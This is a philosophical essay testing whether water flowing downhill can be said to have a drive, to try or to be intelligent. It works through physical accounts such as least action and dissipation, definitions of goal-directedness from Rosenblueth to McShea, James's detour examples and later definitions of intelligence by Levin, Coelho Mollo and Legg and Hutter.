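Suppose a kilogram of water shoots straight up from a fountain and falls back to the nozzle two seconds later, with no air resistance. It rises 4.9 metres, and its action is about −32 joule-seconds. If it hovered at the nozzle for two seconds instead, its action would be zero. The action would also be zero if the water rose and fell in the same way but went twice as high in the same two seconds, because its kinetic and potential energy would cancel over the trip.

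The calculation uses the time and place of landing and compares whole paths. This makes it look as if the water must compare the possible paths before it leaves the nozzle.

The same path has another description with no survey in it. If a whole path has the least action, so does every short stretch of it, because otherwise swapping in a better stretch would improve the whole. Now make the stretch shorter and shorter. In the limit, the requirement depends only on the slope of the potential energy at that point, and it becomes

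mass × acceleration = −dU/dx,

which is the force rule again. Anyone who knows the water's position and velocity at the nozzle can work out the rest moment by moment, without knowing where it will land. Nor does the water hold to its landing point. If a gust catches the jet, the water comes down somewhere else, and a physicist who wants to use the principle has to put in a new endpoint.

This equivalence doesn't prove that the local rule is more fundamental, and some physicists have preferred to start from action. But only behavior that the local rule can't explain would support the claim that water has foresight, and action is just a second way to calculate the same path.

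The economy that impressed Maupertuis also doesn't always hold, because in general the action only has to be stationary. This means that very small changes to the path hardly alter the action, just as a very small step at the top of a mountain pass hardly alters a walker's height, though the pass is neither the highest nor the lowest point around. When water sloshing in a basin is followed for more than half a cycle, some neighbouring paths have less action than the real one. The formula above also leaves out friction, which uses up most of the energy that a stream releases on its way down, so the principle in this form doesn't describe the stream.

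### Intelligence as organised dissipation

Several recent theories try to tie intelligence to thermodynamics, including Fagan's *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2025) and *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026). Fagan starts from dissipation, the conversion of usable energy into heat (through friction, for example), and proposes that intelligent systems organise it and speed it up.

Part of Fagan's paper is a derivation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat, which for one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Fagan extends this to conserved quantities other than energy, such as angular momentum. If an operation merges several distinguishable states into one, and pᵢ is the probability that the system was in state i, the least energy it can cost is

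E = −c Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where c converts information into energy for the quantity in question. For heat, c is the temperature times Boltzmann's constant, which gives Landauer's figure. The derivation assumes that the system keeps its states apart with energy barriers, and that any change to those barriers is slow. Fagan then defines intelligence as the work that a system causes in its surroundings, divided by the information it irreversibly processes.

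As Fagan acknowledges, the connection between intelligence and a general drive in nature is a conjecture. Fagan suggests that where a steep difference in energy keeps driving a system, structures that reduce the difference faster tend to prevail, and that where constraints rule out the crude ways of doing this, the same pressure favours prediction and control. Fagan's example is a fluid heated from below, which forms rolling cells that carry heat upwards faster than still fluid could. The cells illustrate faster dissipation well, but they don't predict or control anything, so they give little support to the part of the conjecture about intelligence.

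Rivers are a puzzle for the conjecture because hydrologists have had some success explaining river networks as arrangements that lose *little* energy for the water they carry. The two ideas may concern different quantities, since a network could waste less energy on each litre and still wear the landscape down faster. Until someone specifies which quantity is supposed to increase, river networks aren't clear evidence for or against the conjecture.

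A stream also wouldn't qualify as intelligent just by dissipating a lot of energy. Fagan subtracts whatever would have happened if the system had been passive, so an avalanche's dissipation doesn't count towards the intelligence of a boulder beside it. A passive stream is hard to define, because water runs downhill when nothing interferes. Where Fagan scores work towards a goal, the goal comes from outside the system, so the theory could measure how well water serves a goal we have picked but couldn't establish that the water has that goal itself.

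Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* describes a physical process with something like foresight built in. This process, "causal entropic forcing", pushes a system towards states that keep as many futures open as possible, and it has reproduced model versions of intelligent behaviour seen in people and some animals. Gravity does not do this. It can pull rain off a ridge, where the water could run down either side, into a closed hollow with no way out.

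### Too many drives and no clear owner

The rule F = −dU/dx holds for a stretched spring and a compass needle as well as for a stream. If moving to lower energy is enough for a drive, a rubber band has a drive to shorten and a nail near a magnet has a drive to reach it. Requiring friction excludes the Moon and an ideal pendulum, but very little in daily life. A defender of the broad notion can accept this, because a drive is only one part of trying and the other parts may be harder to satisfy. But "water has a drive to go down" then means hardly more than "water is heavy and loses energy as it moves".

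It is also unclear whether the drive belongs to the water. Potential energy depends on the distance between the water and the Earth, so it belongs to the two together. The Earth pulls a kilogram of water down with a force of 9.8 newtons, and the water pulls the Earth up with the same force. The Earth hardly moves because it is far more massive. If this pull gives the water a drive to reach the Earth, it also gives the Earth an equal drive to reach the water. Without the Earth, the water would have no drive, whereas a hungry animal stays hungry even when there is no food nearby.

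Surroundings can even reverse the direction in which water moves. Water sinks through air, but it rises from the bottom of a tank of mercury. General relativity adds a further difficulty, because in that theory no gravitational force acts on a freely falling drop. An accelerometer falling beside it would read zero. The measurable force on a stream comes from the ground, which pushes up and keeps the water from falling freely.

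The best reply is that dispositions usually depend on something else to take effect. Salt is soluble even though it can't dissolve without a liquid. In the same way, gravity acts on the water's mass, which the water has wherever it is. This is a fair point, but the mass only disposes the water to fall. The direction depends on the arrangement of other bodies, so the same kilogram of water would fall towards the Moon if it were close enough.

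Fagan decides what a drive belongs to differently, by drawing a system's boundary wherever that makes its efficiency scores highest. A boundary round the water and the Earth together would make the fall an internal rearrangement that does almost no work on anything outside, so the method would probably favour a smaller system. But then the drive would belong to the water because of how we score systems. It is safer to say that gravity drives the water downhill, with the water's own mass as part of the cause. To say that the water drives itself, we would need to find something in it that determines which way is down, and the last serious candidate was Aristotle's natural place.

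## Trying without a mind: the main definitions tested on water

Gravity and friction explain why water moves and where it settles, but on the broad notion, trying requires persistence toward an end as well as a drive. Philosophers and engineers have been defining goal-directed behaviour without reference to minds since the 1940s. Most of them were thinking about missiles, kidneys or animals, and some worked hard to exclude things like water from their definitions.

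### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified the behaviour of animals and machines in the same terms. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and then define narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach, so its behaviour isn't purposeful. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it works by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the thing's course according to how far it still is from the goal.

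A thermostat is the clearest case. The 1943 paper uses a target-seeking torpedo, but Wiener discussed thermostats in a 1948 book, according to *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024). Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. A sensor detects the shortfall, and a switch turns the heater on. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the switch turns the heater off. If someone moves the sensor to a cold garden, the heater keeps running however hot the room gets, because the sensor no longer measures the room's temperature.

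A swimming bacterium also qualifies. It burns its own fuel, compares a nutrient's concentration with its level a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. On average, this takes it towards the source.

Whether a stream's behaviour is active depends on where we draw its boundary, since the energy it releases belongs to the water and the Earth together. A stream easily passes the test for purpose, because anyone can interpret its flow as directed at the valley. But it fails the test for feedback, because it receives no signal from the valley and doesn't respond to ground it has not reached. *The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post that applies the 1943 classification, lists water with rocks and planets as things that lack feedback-controlled purpose, though it doesn't specify which of the tests they fail.

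A lake is harder to exclude. The three-pass lake settles about a quarter of a metre above its lowest pass because the outflow rises with the level. If the inflow doubles from 2 to 4 cubic metres a second, the lake rises until the outflow has doubled too, which deepens the water on the sill from about 24 to 38 centimetres. If the inflow drops, the lake sinks until the outflow matches it again. An engineer would call this negative feedback, although the lake has no sensor.

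One could reply that a thermostat uses a small signal to control a separate and much larger supply of energy, whereas in the lake the water whose level controls the outflow is also the water that flows out. Rosenblueth and colleagues don't say whether the signal has to be separate. Even if the lake meets their definition, its feedback works towards a steady level just above the sill, which is not what someone means by saying that the water is trying to get down.

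The feedback definition also has trouble with some animal behaviour. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for nerve impulses to correct it once it has started. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such movements as purposeful but not teleological, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback.

### Persistence and plasticity

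Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who wrote about goals between the 1950s and the 1970s, described the pattern of behaviour that feedback typically produces. Tugby (2024) summarises their two main conditions in *The property of goal-directedness*. A thing is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, after any disturbance within a certain range, it makes compensatory changes that keep it on course, where a disturbance is something that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon meets both conditions, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

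If someone pours out a bucket of water at ten different places on the slopes around a hollow, the water that doesn't soak in ends up in the same lake each time. Water poured out beyond the ridge ends up somewhere else, so the plasticity holds only within one catchment. If a boulder falls into a channel, the water behind it gets deeper until it flows round or over the boulder. Without that rise, the boulder would have blocked the way, so the rise seems to count as a compensatory change.

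Water therefore meets both conditions, but so does a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any point on the side. One response is to accept the marble and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Nagel himself allowed that a system may cope with a wider or narrower range of disturbances. A marble copes with whatever doesn't push it over the rim, while a river basin returns water to the same river from thousands of square kilometres. (Alex Flint's more recent definition of an "optimizing system" also relies on a range of starting points and disturbances.)

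Nagel nevertheless wanted to exclude the marble, because otherwise nearly every process that restores a balance would count as goal-directed. His model case was the system that keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. He proposed that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur together with any value of the others.

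He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and thereby reduce the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the weights can be any distance apart at any engine speed, because no law of nature connects the two. By contrast, the marble's distance up the side of the bowl, together with the laws of motion, determines the force that pulls it back.

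In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries six versions of this condition and rejects them all. Most of his counterexamples are pendulums, but water would often have worked too. If the condition requires at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because its length changes with the local temperature while gravity acts regardless. A stream also meets it, since the rainfall and the slope of the bed vary separately. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help much, because a steel pendulum above a magnet has them, and so does a stream with the wind blowing down the valley. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes these cases, but it also excludes Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

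Nagel's later version requires that the system's own structure, not just the laws of nature, keeps disturbance and correction in balance. Bedau answers that if someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns, so the bowl's structure matters just as the governor's does. Likewise, if someone cuts away the rim of the hollow that holds a lake, water that the wind pushes aside may never come back.

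A more complex cause would probably not give the marble a goal. Bedau imagines a pendulum with ever more elaborate connections, until the length of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the pendulum still has no goal.

These arguments depend on the premise that pendulums don't have goals, which a defender of the broad notion may not accept. Still, they show that it's difficult to justify attributing goals to kidneys but not to streams by counting variables.

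Bedau himself suggests that the behaviour of a goal-directed system must be good for something. Water flowing downhill is one example of a process that need not benefit anyone. If a creature used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would become part of a goal-directed system without moving any differently. By the same reasoning, water in a millrace can be part of a goal-directed system that includes the mill and the miller, but the goal is the miller's.

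The suggestion requires something that can be better or worse off, but that thing doesn't need a mind. Water is good for a plant whether or not the plant has thoughts. A whirlpool in a draining bath needs more water to continue, but it isn't better off for getting it.

Benefit is an awkward test for single cases, though. A moth that circles a lamp gains nothing by it but still seems to be heading for the light. Bedau could reply that moths navigate by light because doing so usually helps them, but the test would then depend on why the behaviour occurs rather than on whether it brings a benefit.

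### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

The philosopher Larry Wright defined goal-directed behavior entirely by what explains it. A thing does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. For example, engineers wire a thermostat to switch on the heater because doing so warms the room. Bacteria swim as they do because ancestors that swam this way found food and reproduced.

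Water meets the first condition whenever its route leads to the proposed end. If the 9-metre pass leads to the sea, crossing it tends to bring the water to the sea. But water fails the second condition. The lake would spill over the same pass if it led to a desert, so the water doesn't cross *because* the sea is on the other side.

Explaining the flow by a more modest end, such as getting lower, would be circular, because flowing downhill and getting lower are the same event. A comment in the forum thread *Seq Rerun Three Fallacies of Teleology* gives this kind of explanation, that water flows downhill because it has the purpose "flow downhill".

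One of Wright's examples, freshwater plankton that move up and down each day, suggests an experiment. According to Okasha, Wright took their goal to be a constant level of light, because experimenters can change the light artificially and watch the plankton follow it. This goal differs from the movement's benefit to the plankton, which Wright thought was a constant oxygen supply and Okasha thinks is probably something like avoiding predators.

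The equivalent experiment with water is to change one thing at a time and see which changes affect the flow. Tilting a tray turns the water in it at once, but moving the drain at the far end without changing the slope leaves the water upstream flowing as before. By this method, the most we could attribute to water is the goal of reaching the lower ground next to it.

Wright's conditions also admit things they shouldn't. In another paper, Bedau describes a stick that floats down a stream, brushes against a rock and gets stuck there because it creates a backwash that pins it in place. Creating the backwash tends to keep the stick pinned, and the stick keeps creating the backwash because doing so keeps it pinned. Both conditions seem to hold, yet nobody thinks the stick creates the backwash in order to stay against the rock.

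A river channel has the same circular structure, since its depth lets it carry water and the flow keeps it deep. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a single habit to a riverbed. They think a subject with norms of its own requires a whole web of habits that depend on one another, not just one self-reinforcing habit. A defender of Wright who accepted the channel as an example would have to say that the end that explains the behaviour is the channel's survival, and that getting the water downhill is the means.

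Wright's definition excludes the stick if "because" refers only to selection by evolution or by a designer, but then it also excludes all natural water.

### A field that guides from outside

McShea and Babcock attribute persistence and plasticity to a field larger than the thing it directs. A homing torpedo moves within the sound that spreads from a ship, and cells in an embryo move within chemical gradients. If the torpedo strays, it is still inside the field, which directs it back. The field also explains why the torpedo can start from many places.

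Water fits this definition better than any of the others. Gravity and the shape of the land give every point on a hillside a direction, so wherever a splash throws the water, it lands on a slope. Nothing in the water determines which way is down, but that doesn't count against it, because on this theory the torpedo's direction also comes from outside it.

The theory still excludes some things. Nothing around a clockwork toy that walks in a straight line corrects its course, so if someone turns it, it walks off in the new direction. The Moon is inside the Earth's gravitational field, but if a collision changed its orbit, the field wouldn't restore the old one, so the Moon lacks persistence. But the marble in its bowl qualifies, and so do falling rocks, which McShea and Babcock willingly count.

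McShea and Babcock's field-based definition explains guidance well, but it groups together very different responses to guidance. The torpedo has to detect the sound and turn its rudder, and it would stop following the ship if its microphone broke. Water has no equivalent of a microphone, because gravity acts on it directly. If trying includes acting on information received, the torpedo meets that condition and the water doesn't. The definition leaves out this difference, which seems a large omission for an account of trying.

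### Ends that never come about

All of these definitions work best when the thing reaches its goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in the 1960s that much goal-directed behaviour fails to do so. A dog trapped in a cave may paw at the door all night without getting out. Sometimes the goal doesn't exist, as when scientists search for an element that isn't there. A nonexistent goal can't send signals, and no path leads to it, so it is hard to see how definitions based on feedback or plasticity could apply.

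Scheffler's other problem concerns a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when nothing comes out. Observers can't tell from the crouching alone whether the cat is after a mouse or something else. Asking what the cat would do is the natural repair, but it doesn't settle the question, because the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared and, as Scheffler noted, would also go for a bowl of cream.

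Tugby adds that the cat might not go for the mouse if its owner turned up with salmon. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered adding a clause to exclude such obstacles. But if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the repaired definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

These problems turn out differently for water. Water in a reservoir would leave through any low enough gap, so we can describe its end only in general terms, as lower ground. We think that a list of everything the cat would do leaves out what it is after now, whereas a similar list for the water seems to leave nothing out. A defender of the broad notion can say that this makes water an unusually simple case for a definition in terms of behaviour. But the difference also suggests that water lacks what the definition misses in the cat.

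Goals that don't exist are a bigger problem for the broad notion. A person in a sealed room can look for a door that isn't there. Water in a sealed tank presses on the walls, but the pressure isn't directed at a missing exit, because it depends on the depth and would be the same if one of the walls had a door.

Such cases lead some philosophers to say that a thing pursuing a goal must represent that goal internally, or at least have something inside it that acts as a desire. Woodfield held that our core concept of having a goal involves wanting it, and that a broader concept covers inner states sufficiently like wanting. Okasha reports Nagel's objection that nothing in a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to become a frog. The objection seems right, but it does little to show that water can have goals, because water has nothing like genetic material. Mayr required a goal-directed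 process to be guided by an evolved program, and called processes that reach an end through natural law alone "teleomatic."

Nagel preferred to judge by behaviour because we can't usually see a program at work. Okasha replies that how we recognise a goal is a separate question from what it is to have one. The reply also applies to water. If we found an unfamiliar object that kept getting round obstacles to the same place, its behaviour would be good evidence of a goal, but we could still decide it had none once we discovered that it was simply rolling.

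Builder, a simple block-stacking process in Minsky's *Intentions*, rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down. But it only keeps finding blocks and stacking them, so it lacks the description of an end that Minsky's definition of a goal requires.

A definition of trying can require a system to represent its goal without requiring it to have a mind. The philosopher Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. Tugby finds it hard to see how such a simple device could literally represent anything. Beni and Friston require much more than Adams does. For them, a goal is an intended future state, and having one requires a model of what one's actions would lead to. They conclude that people can have goals and the weather cannot. Water doesn't meet even Adams's weaker requirement, because no part of it represents the valley.

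### Failing and stopping

A person who tries can fail, so if water tries, it should be able to fail too. The obvious example is a lake in a closed basin. The Great Salt Lake lies about 1,280 metres above the sea, and each kilogram of its water would release about 12,500 joules if it flowed down to the sea, but evaporation keeps the lake below its rim. Has the water failed to reach the sea, or has it merely stopped flowing?

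Barandiaran and Rama's test requires that explanations in terms of goals leave room for error and that goal-directed behaviour end in a meaningful way. The system must register success and move on, continue in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or coherently abandon the attempt.

Still water doesn't move on to something else or give up. It keeps pressing against the rim of its basin, which looks like persistence, but the pressure at a given depth is the same whether a mountain or lower ground lies behind the rim. The sea presses on its shores in the same way. If this pressure shows that water is still trying, then the sea is still trying too, and it's unclear what would count as success.

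The defender can point to the 12,500 joules. Water in a high basin objectively has much more energy left to release than water in the sea, so we could define failure as getting stuck while there is still energy to release. That definition is clear enough, but it implies that every boulder resting on a hillside has failed, and so has the snow on a mountain. We also choose the sea as the endpoint for measuring that energy. If the purpose of water is only to flow downhill wherever the ground beside it is lower, as the forum comment implies, then the water in the Great Salt Lake has fulfilled it.

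A thermostat can fail in a fuller sense without having a mind. If the heater breaks in January, the room may sink to 12 degrees while the dial is still set to 20. The dial sets a standard that doesn't change when the temperature falls short of it. The thermostat also exposes a weakness in the definition by persistence and plasticity. If a bent sensor makes it hold the room at 15 degrees, persistently and from many starting temperatures, the definition gives it the goal of 15 even though the dial is set to 20. Bedau makes the same objection about malfunctioning systems in general.

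A bacterium can also fail, because some chemicals attract bacteria without feeding them, and a bacterium that keeps swimming towards one may starve. The standard for failure is its need for food, which it would have even if nobody had ever studied it. Water has nothing like the dial or the need for food. We can tell where it was going only from where it ends up, so it can't end up in the wrong place, and trapped water has stopped without failing in the sense that matters for trying.

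### "It's trying to rain"

English speakers say "it's trying to rain" when the sky is dark and a few drops are falling, and they don't mean that the sky has a mind. If "try" already has a literal sense for mindless things, the broad notion may only be that sense made explicit.

The linguist Leonard Talmy's 1988 analysis of "force dynamics" gives some support to this idea. Talmy argued that many ordinary words describe a contest between a thing's inner tendency and something that opposes it. In "the ball kept rolling despite the stiff grass", the ball tends to move, the grass resists, and the ball is stronger. In another of his examples, a plug comes loose and "lets" water flow from a tank. The water tends to flow, and the plug has stopped blocking it. This sounds like ordinary speech. Talmy also noted that physics doesn't single out one of two interacting bodies as the one with the tendency,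 or treat one of the opposing forces as stronger.

So English has literal ways to describe a blocked tendency in a mindless thing. "Try" could be another, meaning roughly that a tendency meets resistance and the outcome is still undecided. This would explain why people say "it's trying to rain" when a few drops fall but not during a downpour. It would also explain why water bulging behind a weak seam in a hose seems to be trying to get out, while a stream running freely down a smooth bed hardly seems to be trying.

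Several things count against this reading. "The shed kept standing despite the gale" is plain description, but "the shed was trying to stay up" sounds figurative, although both report a tendency that meets resistance. If "trying to" simply meant something like "about to", people could say "there's trying to be a storm" as they say "there's about to be a storm", but they don't. And in "it's trying to rain", "it" doesn't refer to the water or anything else in particular, so the idiom, unlike "the water is trying to get down", doesn't attribute trying to an object.

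If "try" had the same literal sense for people and streams, we should also be able to combine them as subjects. "The hiker and the stream both reached the valley" is unremarkable, but "the hiker and the stream were both trying to reach the valley" sounds like a joke. "Trying to rain" is probably a worn metaphor that speakers can easily revive. People say that it tried to rain all morning and then gave up, while hardly anyone extends the leg of a table by talking about its knee. Even if "trying to rain" has become a literal phrase with its own meaning, the broad notion would still need a single sense of "try" that covers both people and streams.

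These are judgments about a handful of sentences, and a survey of speakers could overturn them. But "The cat and the robot vacuum are both trying to get under the sofa" sounds much better than the sentence about the hiker and the stream, though few people think a vacuum cleaner has a mind. Speakers may be responding to how the robot senses an obstacle, backs off and approaches from another angle. If so, the ordinary word "trying" is already partly non-mentalistic, but it applies only to things like feedback devices and not to water.

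In the table, the proposed ends are lower ground for the water, the bottom of the bowl for the ball, the temperature set on the dial for the thermostat and more food for the bacterium.

| Definition or test | Water on a hillside | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No, though a lake's level may qualify | No | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
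| The same, with independent variables | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Yes, on Nagel's reading | Yes, on Nagel's reading |
| Benefit to something | Only if someone uses it | Only if someone uses it | Yes, to its users | Yes |
| Behaviour occurs because it leads to the end | No | No | Yes, through design | Yes, through evolution |
| Guidance by a surrounding field | Yes | Yes | Unclear, as the target is set inside the device | Yes |
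| Inner representation of the end | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Can fail by a standard of its own | No | No | Yes, by its dial | Yes, by its need for food |

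## Intelligence without a mind: obstacles, detours and choice of route

On the broad notion, intelligence begins when a thing finds a way past whatever is blocking it. A thing can have a drive and persist in it without managing this. Most modern accounts of what it takes to get past an obstacle go back to a few examples that the psychologist William James published in 1890.

### Bubbles, filings and Romeo

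In *The Principles of Psychology*, James begins with iron filings that fly to a magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Similarly, air bubbles rise through a pail of water, but if an upturned jar full of water is in their way, they lodge under its base, although moving a short way down to the rim would free them.

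In James's example, Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, and he goes to her just as directly when nothing is in the way. But if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. A frog under the upturned jar also gets past its obstacle, unlike the bubbles. It swims straight up for air, but when it meets the glass, it explores until it has found its way down and round the rim. James writes that the filings follow a fixed path and whether they reach the end depends on accidents, while the lover has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely.

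James concludes from this that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He explains this behaviour mentalistically, saying that in an intelligent agent the idea of the end helps to determine what the agent does. A defender of the broad notion has to keep the pattern of behaviour without James's explanation of it.

Physiologists of the time had already found the pattern where a mind seemed unlikely. When acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took this as evidence of purpose, and James reported their reasoning without endorsing it. Either a headless frog has some sort of mind, or a thing can vary its means without a mind. The broad notion is correct only if the second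 is true.

Recent writers often credit James with a snappier definition: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, give it as James's own, while Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, more cautiously call it "attributed to" James. The sentence isn't in the chapter about Romeo and the frog. The closest phrase there is "the fixed end, the varying means", which James used to describe how to recognise a mind. The popular version doesn't mention a mind, which brings it closer to the broad notion of intelligence.

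### A trickle, a lake and a jar full of air

Like the bubbles, a trickle that runs into a hollow fails James's test, because it stays there even if the rim is low.

A detour in James's sense requires going against the pull, as the frog does when it swims down to reach the air. Rivers that seem to make detours never go against the pull. The Niger rises only about 240 kilometres from the Atlantic, flows inland towards the Sahara, and reaches the sea after more than 4,000 kilometres. But only height affects where the water goes, and the river's surface falls all along the route, so by that measure the water never moves away from the sea.

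A lake has a better claim to intelligence, because it gets over its rim by filling up. A defender can say, in James's terms, that the end, lower ground, stays the same while the route changes. When the way down is blocked, the water rises until it flows out by a new route, and if a landslide closes that one, it leaves by another. The lake's claim doesn't fail just because a trickle alone can't do this. The biologist Michael Levin argues that every intelligence is a collective of parts, and no single brain cell could get Romeo over a wall.

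However, James's bubbles can do the same thing. James seems to have had only a few of them in mind, but if someone keeps blowing, air gathers under the base of the jar and pushes the water out until the pocket of air reaches the rim. From then on, air escapes round the rim and rises to the surface, like an upside-down lake overflowing. Filling a one-litre jar would take about 15,000 bubbles, each five millimetres across. So either James's own example of mindlessness passes the test, or filling up doesn't count as a change of means.

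There are good reasons to say it doesn't count. The frog that gets out is the same frog that was stuck, whereas much of the water that spills from a lake arrived late and was never at the bottom. The lake also depends on inflow. If the stream runs dry when the surface is a metre below the pass, the lake doesn't spill, but the frog can get out without other frogs joining it.

James also noticed that when conditions change, inorganic things arrive at a different end, while intelligent agents change what they do and arrive at the same one. If a landslide shifts a lake's overflow from one pass to another, the water may run to a different sea. Romeo, faced with a higher wall, would still seek Juliet. The water's end stays the same only if we describe it generally, as "lower ground".

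It is also hard to find more than one means by which water gets downhill. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of getting something to drink. People open a refrigerator, ask a waiter or drink from a river, and a thirsty castaway might light a fire to attract a passing ship. These actions have almost nothing in common except their purpose. Water responds to gravity and pressure in the same way whether it is running down a channel, levelling out in a hollow or pouring over a pass.

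The defender can fairly reply that the frog may also follow a single rule, such as "swim up, and after a few bumps try another direction". If one rule with many results is only one means, the frog has only one too. But the frog behaves differently at the same glass after failing for a while, whereas a lake with no inflow behaves the same after a week against its rim. The lake can change its route by accumulating water, but it does not change its means.

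Researchers have turned James's wall into a standard experiment. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* describes how a barrier blocks the direct path to a reward, so the animal must go or reach round it. The barrier may be glass or mesh, straight or V-shaped, and these details affect how well animals do. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that a dog had great difficulty with a small wire fence when the food lay directly behind it. According to *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, the dog kept pushing against the fence, much as the filings press on the card.

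An animal can therefore fail a detour test that it is able to pass. In a comparison of wolves and dogs, *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control* reports that wolves took 22 seconds on average to get round a fence on their first attempt and dogs took 34. Two dogs didn't manage it in the 60 seconds allowed. These dogs differ from a trickle in what happens when conditions change. Köhler blamed the nearness of the food, which suggests that his dog would have done better if the food had attracted it less strongly. A trickle would stay in its hollow even under the Moon's weaker gravity.

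On the second trial a shortcut was open. All the dogs used it, but four wolves ignored it and went round the fence again. Water would have done as well as the dogs, since it runs through any new gap below its surface. It has no habits to mislead it. But it doesn't gain from practice either, whereas the wolves needed only about 10 seconds on their third trial. (The dogs took 33, almost as long as at first.)

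### Definitions that do without the mind

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (Levin, 2022) extends James's idea beyond walls and fences. In this framework, an agent moves through a "problem space", which may be physical space or a set of possible body shapes or patterns of gene activity. For example, when a flatworm is put in water containing barium, its head bursts, and it then grows a new head that barium doesn't harm. The worm does this by changing the activity of relatively few of its genes, even though it would never meet barium in the wild. Levin treats this as finding a route through a very large space.

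On this account, an agent's intelligence is roughly proportional to its ability to use memory and prediction to avoid local maxima, which often means moving away from the goal for a while. A local maximum is the same kind of trap as a river network's local optimum. For water flowing downhill, the equivalent is a hollow. A trickle can't avoid or leave a hollow, so its intelligence would be close to zero.

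Hartl and colleagues, who include Levin, describe competence in a way that fits water more easily. A goal is a target position in a problem space, and a system is competent if it gets there from various starting points by actively reducing its distance from the target. Water on a slope without hollows meets this description, unless "actively" rules it out. But so does paint sliding down a smooth wall, so the version that includes detours fits "finding a way" better.

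Levin thinks we have to determine how much agency a system has by testing which ways of predicting and controlling it work best, rather than by definition. No theory of a thermos's thoughts does better than thermodynamics, so nobody says that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold. But we can't use Newton's laws to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go. By this standard, a stream is like the thermos. People who want to redirect it dig, dam or pump, and thinking of it as clever doesn't give them any further method, such as training it. Levin also writes that a kind of goal-directedness is present throughout physics. One could accept that and still conclude that a stream has a very simple goal and practically no intelligence.

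The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, offers a characterisation that refers only to behaviour, so that it favours no species, origin or material. An intelligent system behaves, often enough, in ways that are

- general, or appropriate in many different circumstances;
- flexible, or appropriately altered when circumstances change;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
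- adaptive, or appropriately altered in the light of past experience.

Water is arguably flexible, since it takes a new route when the ground changes, but it isn't general. Coelho Mollo says that a system isn't general if it behaves appropriately in only one kind of task, such as recognising objects in pictures, and the only task water performs is getting lower. Water isn't adaptive either, unless the bed it carves counts as part of the water.

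Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so one could still say that water has a little intelligence. Coelho Mollo considers a liberal view on which most or all living and artificial systems are intelligent to some degree, but prefers to set a vague threshold for a practical reason. Bacteria may already count as "cognitive", a broader term for systems that process information or maintain themselves in certain ways, and calling them slightly intelligent as well would add no information. Even the liberal view doesn't cover a natural stream, which is neither alive nor artificial.

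The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made generality central in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a score:

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ V

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

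Suppose two tilted trays are equally simple to describe. One rewards whatever reaches its low corner, and the other rewards whatever reaches its high corner. Water would collect the full reward in the first tray and nothing in the second. An agent that adjusted its movements to the rewards it received would make some early mistakes and then do well in both. The definition doesn't require a mind, and it gives water a low score without excluding it. Little of water's success in the first tray is due to the water, since the same behaviour earns nothing in the second.

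Minsky had a different doubt about streams. In *Intelligence*, he writes that he uses the word only in its usual sense, the ability to solve hard problems. He thinks that even animals solve fewer of these than they seem to. No individual bird discovers how to fly, because each one uses a solution that evolution took ages to reach. Water solves even less than a bird does, since the lowest pass is already the lowest before any water arrives, and the water needs no inherited procedure to reach it.

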